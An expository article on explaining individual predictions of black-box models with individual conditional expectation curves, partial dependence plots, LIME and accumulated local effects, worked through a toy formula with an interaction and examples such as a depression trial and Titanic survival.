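# Explaining a single prediction of a black-box model with individual conditional expectation curves and LIME

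## What it means to explain one prediction

Explaining a single prediction means giving a person an account of why a fitted model returned its output for one particular case, such as a loan applicant or a house. People need such accounts because many of the models that predict best, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are too big to read. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves and Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) both produce them using only the model's inputs and outputs. An ICE curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. LIME fits a small, readable model to the big model's outputs around the case and uses the small model's coefficients as the explanation.

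*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, illustrates the purpose of explaining a prediction with the example of a doctor using a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can then use their knowledge of flu to judge whether the prediction rests on sensible grounds. The paper also cites a case in which patients' ID numbers correlated heavily with the outcome in both the training and the validation data. Accuracy on the validation data cannot reveal this flaw because the validation data share it, but a list of the features behind one prediction would include the ID number.

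### The model as a function

A black-box model is a function $f$ that takes a list of feature values and returns one number. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its features, assume nothing about the structure of $f$. If the model predicts a quantity, the number is the predicted value. For classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues use the probability of one class, and they explain each class separately when there are several. Sarpong and Commey prefer the raw score that a multi-class model computes before converting it into a probability. The choice matters because a feature with a constant effect on the score has a shrinking effect on the probability as that probability approaches 0 or 1.

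"Black box" describes how one uses $f$. It doesn't require that $f$ be secret, and a formula printed on paper counts if all one does is feed it inputs and look at what comes out. That makes it possible to test an explanation method on a model whose behaviour is fully known. The running example here is

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=0.2\,x_1-5\,x_2+10\,x_2\,[x_3\ge 0],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if $x_3$ is at or above 0, and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent of each other, and each is uniform between −1 and 1. The formula comes from Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, the paper that introduced ICE. They added random noise to it, drew 1,000 observations and trained a boosted-tree model on the result. Leaving out the noise and treating the formula itself as the black box costs some realism, but it supplies a right answer to hold every explanation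 against.

The instance, meaning the one case whose prediction wants explaining, is $x_1=0.7$, $x_2=0.75$, $x_3=0.6$. Since 0.6 is above 0, the bracket equals 1, and

$$f(0.7,\,0.75,\,0.6)=0.14-3.75+7.5=3.89.$$

Collecting the terms in $x_2$ gives it a multiplier of $-5+10\,[x_3\ge 0]$, so the slope is +5 when $x_3$ is at or above 0 and −5 when it is below. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 therefore raises the prediction by 0.5 when $x_3\ge 0$ and lowers it by 0.5 otherwise. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the value of another.

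Models fitted to real data can also contain interactions. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a flexible tree-based model to data from 156 patients in a depression trial who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. On average, the choice of treatment made no difference to the predicted symptom score, but switching an individual patient's treatment changed the prediction by anywhere from −3 to +3 points, a clinically large range on that scale. The model generally predicted better outcomes with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

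### Local and global explanations

A local explanation describes how the model behaves at or near one instance. An example is "For this case, the prediction rises by 5 for each unit increase in $x_2$", which is true as long as $x_3$ does not change. The global claim that the prediction rises with $x_2$ is false for half of all cases.

The best-known global picture of a feature's effect is the partial dependence plot (PDP), which dates from Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*. Most of that paper concerns gradient boosting, a way to build a predictor by adding up many small decision trees. The PDP appears in its section on interpretation, as an answer to a practical difficulty: one can graph a function of one or two variables, but not of ten. Friedman's solution was to average the others away. Write $x_S$ for the feature of interest and $x_C$ for all the rest. For a dataset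 of $N$ cases, the PDP is

$$\bar f_S(x_S)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_S,\;x_{C,i}).$$

The procedure sets the feature of interest to one value in every row of the dataset, leaves the rest of each row unchanged, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the outputs. It then repeats these steps for the next value.

In the example, when $x_2$ is set to 0.75, rows with $x_3$ at or above 0 give predictions of about 3.75, give or take the small $x_1$ term, and the rest give about −3.75. Half the rows fall on each side, so the average is 0. The predictions cancel in the same way at every other value of $x_2$, so its PDP is flat. The PDP for $x_3$ is also flat, because $x_2$ averages 0. Only the PDP for $x_1$ is sloped, with a slope of 0.2. Someone who saw only these three plots would conclude that $x_1$ alone matters to this model, when it accounts for about 0.16% of the variance in the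 predictions. Goldstein and colleagues got a similar flat line for $x_2$ from their boosted trees, and called the conclusion a reader might draw from it "plainly wrong".

Friedman knew about this danger. He wrote that the average is a useful summary if the feature's effect does not depend too strongly on the other features, and that it describes the effect completely if the model is either a sum or a product of two parts, only one of which involves the feature. The product case also requires that the part without the feature does not average to zero. If we drop the tiny $x_1$ term from the example, the model is exactly a product, $x_2$ times a factor that equals either +5 or −5, but the plot is still flat because that factor averages to zero.

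He also suggested computing the curve separately for a few randomly chosen cases to check how far those curves differ from the average. Goldstein and colleagues, whose paper first circulated as a preprint in 2013, turned this side remark into their main display. They drew one curve for every case in the dataset, so the PDP is the average of the ICE curves. They still aimed to understand the model as a whole, with hundreds of curves on one plot. Near the end of the paper, they propose the use that matters for a single prediction, which is to take one new observation and draw a curve for each of its features.

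### Two questions about the same case

A person who wants a prediction explained may want to know how it would change if some feature were different. A rejected applicant, for example, might ask what effect a higher income would have had. ICE curves address this kind of question. For the instance above, lowering $x_2$ from 0.75 to 0.25 reduces the prediction from 3.89 to 1.39. Lowering $x_3$ from 0.6 to 0.1 leaves it at 3.89, but lowering $x_3$ to −0.1 reduces it to −3.61.

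The person may instead be asking which features account for the prediction as it stands. In a clinic, the question is why this patient received this prediction, according to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026). LIME addresses this question, as does its main alternative, SHAP, which divides the prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, classifies both as attribution methods, which explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects. He classifies ICE separately, as a method that shows how sensitive the prediction is to individual features.

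The attribution question is much the harder of the two to pin down. Of the predicted 3.89, 0.14 belongs to $x_1$. The remaining 3.75 comes from $x_2$ and $x_3$ jointly, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide it. One option is to set each feature to 0 in turn and see how much the prediction drops. That gives 3.75 to $x_2$ and nothing to $x_3$, since $x_3=0$ still satisfies the condition in the bracket. The three shares add up to 3.89, which makes this answer look better than it is. If we instead compare the instance with an otherwise identical case whose $x_3$ is negative, $x_3$ is worth 7.5. If we compare it with the average over all values of $x_3$, $x_3$ is worth 3.75. All of these figures are correct, and they differ because each one measures the prediction against a different reference.

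Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." For LIME, they say the decisive assumption lies in the artificial inputs it generates around the instance, which define the neighbourhood. An ICE curve also depends on choices, but every point on it is an actual output of $f$, whereas a LIME coefficient is an estimate from a second model. Molnar concludes from this difference that LIME and SHAP may be less suitable than single-feature curves when someone has to justify a high-stakes decision. That seems fair, though a curve for one feature at a time may also leave the person asking "why?" without an answer.

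### Surrogate models and the origin of LIME

The second model, called a surrogate, is a simple model, usually linear, fitted to imitate the outputs of a complicated one. Its training targets are the black box's predictions, not the true outcomes, and the hope is that what one learns from the surrogate also holds for the black box.

The idea is older than LIME. Craven and Shavlik were extracting decision trees from trained neural networks in 1996. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the earlier approaches approximated the black box globally, which makes it hard for them to be accurate about any one case. The example is an extreme case of this problem. The linear model that best approximates $f$ over the whole range of the features is $0.2\,x_1$, which gives zero weight to the two features that have nearly all the influence on its output. Using curves instead of straight lines doesn't help if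 each feature still contributes separately. But among cases with $x_3$ at or above 0, the linear model $0.2\,x_1+5\,x_2$ reproduces $f$ perfectly.

Ribeiro and colleagues therefore require only that the surrogate match the black box in the vicinity of the instance, which they call local fidelity. A feature that matters globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. The explanation depends heavily on how large the vicinity is. In the example, a vicinity that reaches across $x_3=0$ mixes cases where the slope in $x_2$ is +5 with cases where it is −5, so the surrogate's coefficient for $x_2$ will fall somewhere between the two.

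### Explaining the model or explaining the world

Both methods describe $f$, but people often take them to describe the process that generated the data as well. Goldstein and colleagues point out that an interaction found in a plot matters to a researcher who will use the fitted model for prediction, whether or not the interaction is real, because it will affect the predictions. If the researcher instead wants to know whether the interaction exists in the process that generated the data, the plot alone isn't enough, and they propose a statistical test. Several models may also predict about equally well yet call for different interpretations, so a faithful explanation of one of them is weak evidence about the world.

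The two aims can lead to different explanations even in a simple case. Suppose that, contrary to the set-up above, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal in the data, and consider only cases with $x_3$ at or above 0. Among the cases that occur, the prediction would rise by 5.2 for each unit of $x_1$, although the formula gives $x_1$ a weight of only 0.2. An explanation of the model should report the 0.2, while an explanation of the patterns in the data might reasonably give $x_1$ a larger share, since it carries the same information as $x_2$.

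Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, studied this choice for Shapley values, the game-theoretic quantities behind SHAP, and concluded that neither option is better in general. They worked through one application in credit risk and one in biological discovery, and a different option did better in each. The newer literature has not produced a winner. The 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey still presents the two as separate definitions, which agree only when the features are independent. (In the running example they are, so the issue does not arise there.) *Statistics and explainability*, *Statistics and explainability* (2024)

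 puts the order of work differently: understand the process behind the data first and the black box second, so that any disparity between them shows.

The curve shows what $f$ would return if someone typed a different value of $x_2$ into the model, which may differ from what would happen to a patient or a borrower whose circumstances really changed. Attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Sarpong and Commey remark that authors rarely state these assumptions and that the assumptions hold even more rarely. *Ceteris Paribus Plots*, another chapter of Molnar's book, warns that the risk of a causal reading may be greater with single-feature curves because they are so easy to show to non-experts. In the depression model, for example, changing a patient's entry from married to unmarried would generally shift the predictions towards paroxetine, but this does not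 show that a divorce makes the drug work.

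## Drawing and reading an ICE curve

Drawing an ICE curve takes a short loop of code. Choose one feature of the instance and a grid of values for it. For each grid value, copy the instance, overwrite the chosen feature with that value and run the model on the altered copy. Then plot the outputs against the grid values, join the points and put a dot at the feature's actual value. For an instance $x$ with $p$ features, the curve for feature $j$ is

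$$\mathrm{ICE}_j(z)=f(x_1,\dots,x_{j-1},\,z,\,x_{j+1},\dots,x_p),$$

where $z$ runs over the grid. The height of the dot is the prediction that wants explaining. The dot is also the only point on the curve that certainly belongs to a real case. The others are hypothetical, and some may require extrapolation, meaning feature combinations for which the model had little or no training data.

The curves for the running example can be worked out by hand. With $x_1$ at 0.7 and $x_3$ at 0.6, replacing $x_2$ with $z$ gives $0.14-5z+10z=0.14+5z$. This is a straight line from −4.86 at the left edge to 5.14 at the right, with the dot at $z=0.75$, where the height is 3.89. The curve for $x_3$ is flat at −3.61 for $z<0$, jumps by 7.5 at $z=0$ and stays at 3.89 from there on. The curve for $x_1$ is $3.75+0.2z$, which rises by only 0.4 over the feature's range.

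The $x_3$ curve shows why it is useful to draw the whole curve. Its slope at the dot is zero, so a single number for the local effect of $x_3$ would also be zero. The whole curve shows that the prediction stays the same unless $x_3$ falls by more than 0.6, when it changes abruptly.

### One instance, all its features

Biecek and Burzykowski, in *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, call an ICE curve a ceteris paribus profile, after the Latin for "other things held constant". Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, describe an ICE plot as a collection of such curves. An ICE plot usually shows one feature for many instances, whereas Biecek and Burzykowski plot profiles of every feature for one instance, as the three curves above do.

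Profiles stay legible in tiny panels, so *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* recommends a grid of small plots, one per feature, with the most important first. With hundreds of features, there are still too many plots to look through. The panels also need the same vertical scale. Otherwise, the 0.4 rise for $x_1$ would fill its panel just as the rise of 10 for $x_2$ fills the next one, and the two features would look equally influential.

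### Choosing the grid

Goldstein and colleagues use every value that the feature takes in the dataset as a grid point. This puts the most points where the data are densest and stays within the observed range. With 1,000 instances and 1,000 distinct values, a full ICE plot needs a million queries per feature, while the curve for a single instance needs only 1,000. A grid of quantiles, such as percentiles, also follows the density of the data but needs fewer queries.

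Software mostly uses evenly spaced grid points. DALEX, the R package that accompanies Biecek and Burzykowski's chapter, uses 101 by default. scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, places 100 between the feature's 5th and 95th percentiles. Cutting off the tails stops a few extreme values from stretching the axis, but it can also exclude the instance's value. In the example, the percentiles are about −0.9 and 0.9, so an instance with $x_2=0.95$ would have no dot on its curve. The example's instance, at 0.75, is within this range but falls between two grid points. Adding the instance's value to the grid solves both problems.

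A coarse grid can also misrepresent the shape. With five evenly spaced points from −0.9 to 0.9, the line joining them turns the cliff in $x_3$ into a ramp from −0.45 to 0, though $f$ has no such gradual rise. With 100 points, the ramp is less than 0.02 wide and looks like a cliff. This matters most for models built from decision trees, whose predictions change only in steps. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* compares two models of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, using a 47-year-old man in first class as the instance. As his age varies, the logistic regression gives a smooth curve, and the random forest, an average of many decision trees, gives a more jagged one. The predicted chance of survival goes up substantially below age 20 in the regression, but only below about 13 in the forest.

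For a categorical feature, the grid is the list of categories, and bars show the predictions better than a line. The random forest gives the same passenger a 24.6% chance of survival. Changing his class to second lowers this to 5.4%, and changing it to deck crew raises it to 45.4%. The chapter's text says the change to restaurant staff is the largest, but its printed output gives a 9.2% chance of survival for that class, which is a smaller change than either of these. The scikit-learn code, which Debian copies in *_partial_dependence.py*, also uses a numerical feature's distinct values as the grid when there are fewer of them than grid points.

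Joining categories with a line suggests an order that they may not have. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* joins chest pain types this way for a model of heart disease, where type 3 is non-anginal pain and type 4 is no symptoms. Some patients' curves rise sharply between the two, but the slope is there only because the coding puts those types next to each other.

### Comparing two instances

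Call the running instance A, and let B be a second instance that differs only in having $x_3=-0.6$. Its prediction is −3.61.

| Feature varied | Curve for A ($x_3=0.6$) | Curve for B ($x_3=-0.6$) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $3.75+0.2z$ | $-3.75+0.2z$ | Parallel, 7.5 apart |
| $x_2$ | $0.14+5z$ | $0.14-5z$ | Cross at $z=0$ |
| $x_3$ | −3.61 below 0, 3.89 from 0 up | The same | Identical, with dots on opposite sides of the jump |

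The $x_3$ curves coincide because A and B differ only in $x_3$, and drawing the curves overwrites that value. The $x_2$ curves run in opposite directions, and their average is flat at 0.14. The same cancellation over the whole dataset produces the flat PDP for $x_2$. In the ICE plot that Goldstein and colleagues drew for their boosted trees in 2014, the $x_2$ curves were approximately straight lines, some rising and some falling.

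Newer models have the same problem, because it comes from the averaging. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, simulated an outcome equal to $x_1^2\,x_2\,(1+x_3)$ plus noise, with independent features and $x_3$ averaging −1. The factor $1+x_3$ then averages zero, so the true PDP for $x_1$ is exactly flat. Every model they fitted to 100,000 simulated cases gave a PDP close to zero. The ICE curves for $x_1$ computed from the formula are parabolas, opening upwards for some cases and downwards for others.

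Curves are parallel when the model contains no interaction between the plotted feature and the rest. To see why, write $x_S$ for the plotted feature and $x_C$ for the others, and suppose that

$$f(x_S,x_C)=g(x_S)+r(x_C).$$

At any value of $x_S$, the gap between the curves of instances $i$ and $k$ is $r(x_{C,i})-r(x_{C,k})$. This does not depend on $x_S$, so the curves are parallel. Conversely, if the gap is constant for every possible pair of instances, all the curves have the same shape and differ only by a constant that depends on $x_C$, which is the additive formula again. A real plot shows only some of the possible instances over a limited range of $x_S$, so parallel curves rule out an interaction only for those instances and that range.

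Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations of $x_1^2+x_2$ plus noise and fitted a sum of smooth functions, including an unnecessary one that allowed the two features to interact. The ICE curves for $x_1$ were nearly parallel parabolas, so the extra term added little interaction to the fitted model. A PDP could not have shown this, because it has only one line.

When the curves aren't parallel, the usual way to find out which other feature is responsible is to colour them by a candidate feature. In the running example, colouring the $x_2$ curves by the sign of $x_3$ separates the rising lines from the falling ones perfectly. Goldstein and colleagues did the same with a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston census tracts from features such as the age of the homes. The PDP for age was nearly flat, but the predicted price tended to rise with age in tracts where homes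 had more rooms than the median and to fall in the other tracts.

With a single instance, there are no other curves to compare. A's curve for $x_2$ is a rising line, and it doesn't show that the line would fall if $x_3$ were negative. Changing a second feature and redrawing the curve can reveal this kind of dependence. Varying both features over a two-dimensional grid can too, but the resulting surface is harder to read.

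### Centred and derivative curves

When the curves start at very different heights, it is hard to compare their shapes. A centred ICE plot (c-ICE) removes the differences in height by subtracting from each curve its own value at a common anchor $x^*$:

$$f^{(i)}_{\text{cent}}(x_S)=f(x_S,\,x_{C,i})-f(x^*,\,x_{C,i}).$$

All curves are then zero at the anchor. Goldstein and colleagues found the curves easiest to read when the anchor is the smallest or largest observed value, because the far end of each curve shows the cumulative effect of moving the feature across its whole range. In their Boston plot, with the anchor at the lowest age, these effects differed between tracts by up to about 14% of the range of prices.

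Anchoring the example's curves at −1 turns A's curve for $x_2$ into a line from 0 up to 10, and B's into a line from 0 down to −10. The centred curves for $x_1$ all collapse into a single line from 0 to 0.4, as they do for any feature without interactions. But centring removes the original prediction levels. Both $x_2$ curves now start at 0, although the prediction at $x_2 = -1$ is −4.86 for A and 5.14 for B.

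*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean as the anchor instead, which turns the two $x_2$ lines into an X with its ends at 5 and −5. For explaining one prediction, the instance's own value is arguably the best anchor, because the curve then shows the change from the actual prediction.

A derivative ICE plot (d-ICE) shows the slope of each curve instead of its height. In an additive model, the slope is $g'(x_S)$ for every instance, so all the lines coincide. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the standard deviation of the slopes at each value of the feature to show where the slopes differ. For $x_2$ in the example, half the slopes are +5 and half are −5, so their standard deviation is 5 everywhere.

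For $x_3$, the slope is zero except at the jump, where it does not exist. In the boosted trees, the slopes varied strongly for $x_3$ between about −0.025 and 0.025 and very little elsewhere. Goldstein and colleagues call this range a region of interaction. The term needs some care, because the same interaction between $x_2$ and $x_3$ appears as a narrow spike in the plot for $x_3$ and as a constant gap across the whole plot for $x_2$. Tree models predict in flat steps, which have no useful slopes, so the procedure smooths each curve before differentiating it. A different smoother would give a spike of a different width.

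### Probability or log-odds

For a classifier, the vertical axis can show a probability $p$ or a score such as the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. scikit-learn can plot either (*Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*). The choice can affect whether the curves are parallel. Suppose two people have log-odds of 0 and 3, and raising some feature adds 1 to both. Their log-odds curves are parallel. In probabilities, the first person goes from 0.50 to 0.73 and the second from 0.95 to 0.98, so the curves are not parallel and the plot appears to show an interaction.

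Both plots are correct, since "no interaction" means that effects add up, and effects that add up on one scale generally don't on the other. Log-odds suit someone who wants to know whether the model treats the feature the same way for everyone, whereas a patient deciding whether to act on a risk needs the probability. Goldstein and colleagues used centred log-odds for a random forest that predicted diabetes in 332 people. The average curve rose with the thickness of the upper-arm skin fold, yet many people with thick folds had flat curves. If every tree in a forest votes the same way, however, the estimated probability is 0 or 1 and the log-odds are infinite.

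### What the curve estimates

The name "individual conditional expectation" comes from what a regression model estimates. A model trained to minimise squared error estimates the average outcome among cases that share a given set of feature values. Statisticians call this average a conditional expectation and write it $E[Y\mid X=x]$. An ICE curve therefore estimates

$$E[Y\mid X_S=z,\;X_C=x_C]$$

as $z$ varies. In the example with Goldstein and colleagues' noise added back, $f$ is exactly this average. A's curve for $x_2$ then gives the mean outcome among cases with $x_1=0.7$, $x_3=0.6$ and $x_2=z$.

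In the name "individual conditional expectation", "individual" refers to a row of data more than to a person. Two patients with identical recorded features get identical curves, even if they would respond differently to a treatment. Moving along a curve means comparing groups of cases that differ in the plotted feature. The term "conditional expectation" fits models that estimate a mean outcome better than it fits others. A model trained on absolute error estimates the median instead, and a classifier's raw score is not an average outcome.

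### The depression trial

In their 2014 analysis of the depression trial, Goldstein and colleagues applied these tools to the treatment, a feature with only two values, cognitive therapy and paroxetine. The outcome was each patient's score on the Hamilton scale after 15 weeks, with a lower score meaning fewer symptoms. A conventional analysis, which assumed the treatment shifts every patient's score by the same amount, had found no significant difference between the two. Goldstein and colleagues instead gave their tree-based model each patient's treatment and 37 other facts about the patient.

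With therapy coded as 0 and paroxetine as 1, each ICE curve is a line segment joining the prediction under the treatment the patient received to the prediction under the alternative. The segments crossed, and centring them at therapy made the right-hand end of each one equal to the predicted effect of switching that patient to paroxetine. Negative effects favour paroxetine and positive ones favour therapy. The effects range from −3 to +3 points, a span of almost 20% of the range of scores in the trial.

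Each predicted effect is the difference between two model outputs, and no patient was observed under both treatments. The model explained about 40% of the variance in the scores of the patients it was fitted to. With 37 covariates and 156 patients, that figure probably overstates how well the model would predict the scores of new patients.

A flexible model can also produce crossing lines from noise. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues generated 19 artificial datasets in which the treatment effect was the same for everyone, refitted the model to each, and hid the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. The real one was easy to pick out, which would happen by luck one time in 20. This is fair evidence that the effect of treatment varies between patients, but much weaker evidence that any particular patient's 3 points are right.

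### Too many curves

With thousands of instances, an ICE plot turns into a solid band. The simplest fix is to draw fewer curves. Goldstein and colleagues plotted only a fraction of the 5,000 wines in another of their examples, and scikit-learn draws at most 1,000 curves by default. For a single prediction, highlighting its curve against the others is more useful. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) draws one patient's curve in red, with the rest of the dataset in grey and the PDP in yellow. As one feature of the electrocardiogram varies, the patient's predicted risk moves in the same direction as the average but stays below it.

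Palar and colleagues summarize each ICE curve with a number, its standard deviation over the feature's range, which they use to measure how much the feature changes that one prediction. The average of these values over all instances gives the feature's overall importance, and their spread across instances is meant to reveal interactions. The values for the running example are as follows.

| Feature | Standard deviation of the PDP | Standard deviation of A's curve | Average over all instances | Spread across instances |
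|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 1.44 |

As Palar and colleagues intended, the average detects effects that the PDP misses. It ranks $x_2$ and $x_3$ far above $x_1$, the only feature that matters according to the PDP. They prove that, for models built from sums and products of single-feature functions, the PDP figure never exceeds the average. The restriction seems unnecessary, since the triangle inequality gives the same result for any model. For A alone, $x_2$ and $x_3$ swap places in the ranking, because the jump in $x_3$ is proportional to $x_2$, and A's value of $x_2$ is large.

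The spread is zero for $x_2$, the same as for $x_1$, even though $x_2$ is involved in a strong interaction that reverses the slope of its curves. A standard deviation has no sign, so lines with slopes of +5 and −5 get the same value. A large spread is evidence of an interaction, but a spread of zero does not rule one out.

Palar and colleagues also detect this case by measuring the correlation between each ICE curve and the PDP. The PDP represents the trend of every curve if all the correlations are 1, but not if they vary a lot. The correlation is undefined when the PDP is perfectly flat, as it is for $x_2$ in theory, so they ignore it whenever the PDP's standard deviation is below 0.5% of the ICE curves' average standard deviation. They treat such a flat PDP as a reason to look at the individual curves.

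A real sample will rarely be so evenly balanced. If 510 of 1,000 cases have $x_3$ at or above 0, the PDP for $x_2$ has a slope of 0.1 instead of 0, and the ratio is 2%, well above the cut-off. The correlation is then +1 for those 510 cases and −1 for the other 490, which reveals the interaction. The signs themselves mean little, because they would all reverse if 490 cases had $x_3$ at or above 0 instead of 510.

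## Checking whether an ICE curve can be believed

Every grid point on an ICE curve is an actual output of $f$, so we can largely trust the curve as a record of the model's behaviour. Whether we can also use it to infer how outcomes vary among real cases, or what would happen to this case if the feature really changed, depends on the training data and on facts about the world that the plot doesn't show.

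### Curves through impossible cases

Features are often correlated, so changing only one can produce an impossible case. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. A method that shuffles pregnancy status without regard to gender queries the model about pregnant men as often as about pregnant women. The model still returns a prediction for each pregnant man, and a plot does not distinguish these predictions from the others.

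In the running example the features are independent, so every combination can occur. Suppose instead that $x_2$ and $x_3$ always have the same sign. Then $-5x_2+10x_2[x_3\ge 0]$ equals $5|x_2|$ in every case that can occur, and the model

$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3)=0.2\,x_1+5\,|x_2|$$

makes exactly the same predictions as $f$ for all of them. Both give 3.89 for instance A. But A's curve for $x_2$ is the straight line $0.14+5z$ under $f$ and the V-shape $0.14+5|z|$ under $g$, so at $z=-0.75$ one model returns −3.61 and the other 3.89. A's curve for $x_3$ jumps by 7.5 under $f$ and is flat under $g$. No dataset of this kind, however large, could show which model is right, because they differ only at inputs that never occur.

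Goldstein and colleagues built a similar gap into a simulation in 2014. The outcome was $10x_1^2$, plus 1 if $x_2$ was at or above 0, plus a little noise. Cases were equally likely to fall in any of three quadrants, but none fell in the quadrant where both features are positive. They fitted a random forest to 1,000 cases and drew the curves for $x_1$, with a dot at each case's actual value. On the curves of cases with positive $x_2$, all the dots lie to the left of zero. The curves still rise to the right of zero, roughly in proportion to $x_1^2$, although there are no data for such cases there.

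The forest has presumably carried over the pattern from cases with negative $x_2$. The formula happens to continue that way, so the extrapolation is about right. But if the true outcome were 0 everywhere in the empty quadrant, the 1,000 observations, and therefore the curves, would be the same. Goldstein and colleagues add that other algorithms would probably extrapolate differently and that whether an extrapolation is acceptable depends on the application.

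Goldstein and colleagues found a real case of extrapolation in a neural network that predicts tasters' scores for 5,000 Portuguese white wines from 11 chemical measurements. For many low-alcohol wines, the predicted score falls as pH increases and then starts to rise. No low-alcohol wines have a pH in the range where the curve rises. Goldstein and colleagues think the rise probably comes from the high-alcohol wines, whose scores tend to increase with pH.

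### Why flexible models go wrong away from the data

Hooker and Mentch explain the mechanism with an even simpler simulation. The outcome is $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. They trained random forests on 200 cases each. Where there was data, the predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$, but in the empty corners they also depended on $x_2$.

This happens because each tree divides the feature space into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each one. A rectangle that covers the corner with high $x_1$ and low $x_2$ must extend until it includes some data. It can extend towards higher $x_2$, where both features are high and the prediction is high, or towards lower $x_1$, where both are low and the prediction is low. The forest averages over trees of both kinds, so an ICE curve for $x_2$ that runs into the corner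 has a slope, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the outcome.

Neural networks fail in a different way. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind, the networks' predictions differed from each other much more in the corners than near the data. A linear regression has neither problem, because its ICE curve is a straight line with the same slope everywhere. Hooker and Mentch conclude that the harm requires both correlated features and a flexible model, which is a very common combination. But a linear regression also extrapolates, and it will be just as wrong if the true relationship is curved.

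Their paper is mainly about importance scores that come from shuffling a feature. A later version, with Zhou as a third author, has the conclusion as its title, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. The criticism still stands, since *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) finds extrapolation errors in all non-trivial approaches to variable importance. The same concern applies to ICE curves, and to LIME when it samples features independently, because both query the model at the same kinds of input.

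### Marking the supported part

The simplest remedy is to show which part of the curve is supported by data. Goldstein and colleagues do this with the dots, which works when the plot has many curves. For a single curve, Hooker and Mentch draw a solid line over plausible values and a broken line elsewhere. They count a value as plausible if it is within two standard deviations of the feature's expected value, given the instance's other features.

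If two features follow a normal distribution with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9, then among cases with a value of 1 on the first feature, the second has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The solid part of the curve covers two standard deviations either side of the mean, so it runs from about 0.03 to 1.77. It would run from −2 to 2 if the first feature were ignored.

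Hooker and Mentch could calculate the range because they had generated the data themselves. With real data one has to estimate it. A rough way is to find the rows most like the instance on the other features and look at their values of the plotted feature. With dozens of features, hardly any rows will resemble the instance on all of them, so someone has to decide which features matter.

Marking can change the explanation a good deal. When $x_2$ and $x_3$ always share a sign, the solid parts of A's curves for both features run from 0 to 1, and $f$ and $g$ agree on those parts. The solid part of the curve for $x_3$ is flat. The jump of 7.5, which stands out most on that curve, leads only to cases that don't exist.

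Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the solid parts of many curves to get a safer PDP can be badly misleading. Different cases contribute at different points along the axis, so the average also picks up the effects of correlated features. In the earlier case where $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, this would give $x_1$ a slope of 5.2 instead of 0.2.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, found a way to average without this error. His accumulated local effects (ALE) plot adds up small differences in prediction. It starts by dividing the feature's range into $K$ intervals with about the same number of cases in each. For every case in an interval, it moves the feature to the upper end and then to the lower end, leaves the other features alone and takes the difference between the two predictions.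 It averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right:

$$\tilde f_j(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(x)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{interval }k}\big[f(z_k,\,x_{i,\setminus j})-f(z_{k-1},\,x_{i,\setminus j})\big].$$

Here $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the ends of interval $k$, $n_k$ is the number of cases in it, $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$, and $x_{i,\setminus j}$ are the features of case $i$ other than $j$. The last step shifts the curve to average zero over the data. Each case moves only to the edges of its own interval, so the queries stay close to real data. Each difference is between two predictions for the same case, so the effects of correlated features mostly cancel.

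In the version of the example where $x_2$ and $x_3$ share a sign, the slope is −5 for every case with negative $x_2$ and +5 for every case with positive $x_2$. As long as one of the interval boundaries is at 0, the ALE plot for $x_2$ is the V-shape $5|x_2|-2.5$ for both $f$ and $g$. The PDPs still differ, with a flat line for $f$ and a V for $g$.

Apley tested the method by fitting a single regression tree to 200 cases scattered closely around the line $x_1=x_2$, with an outcome of exactly $x_1+x_2^2$. The tree's PDP was much too high at low values of $x_1$ because the tree overestimated the outcome in a corner with no cases. The ALE plots were close to the truth for both features. ALE plots also need only two queries per case, whatever the number of intervals, while a PDP with 50 grid points needs 50.

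ALE still extrapolates a little when it moves cases to the edges of their intervals, and Borgonovo and colleagues propose restricted designs to limit this. A bigger drawback for explaining a single prediction is that an ALE plot is an average, and the instance contributes only one small difference to it, the one across its own interval. In the original example, with independent features, the ALE plot for $x_2$ is flat, like the PDP, although A's own curve rises by 5 per unit.

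### Curves for subgroups

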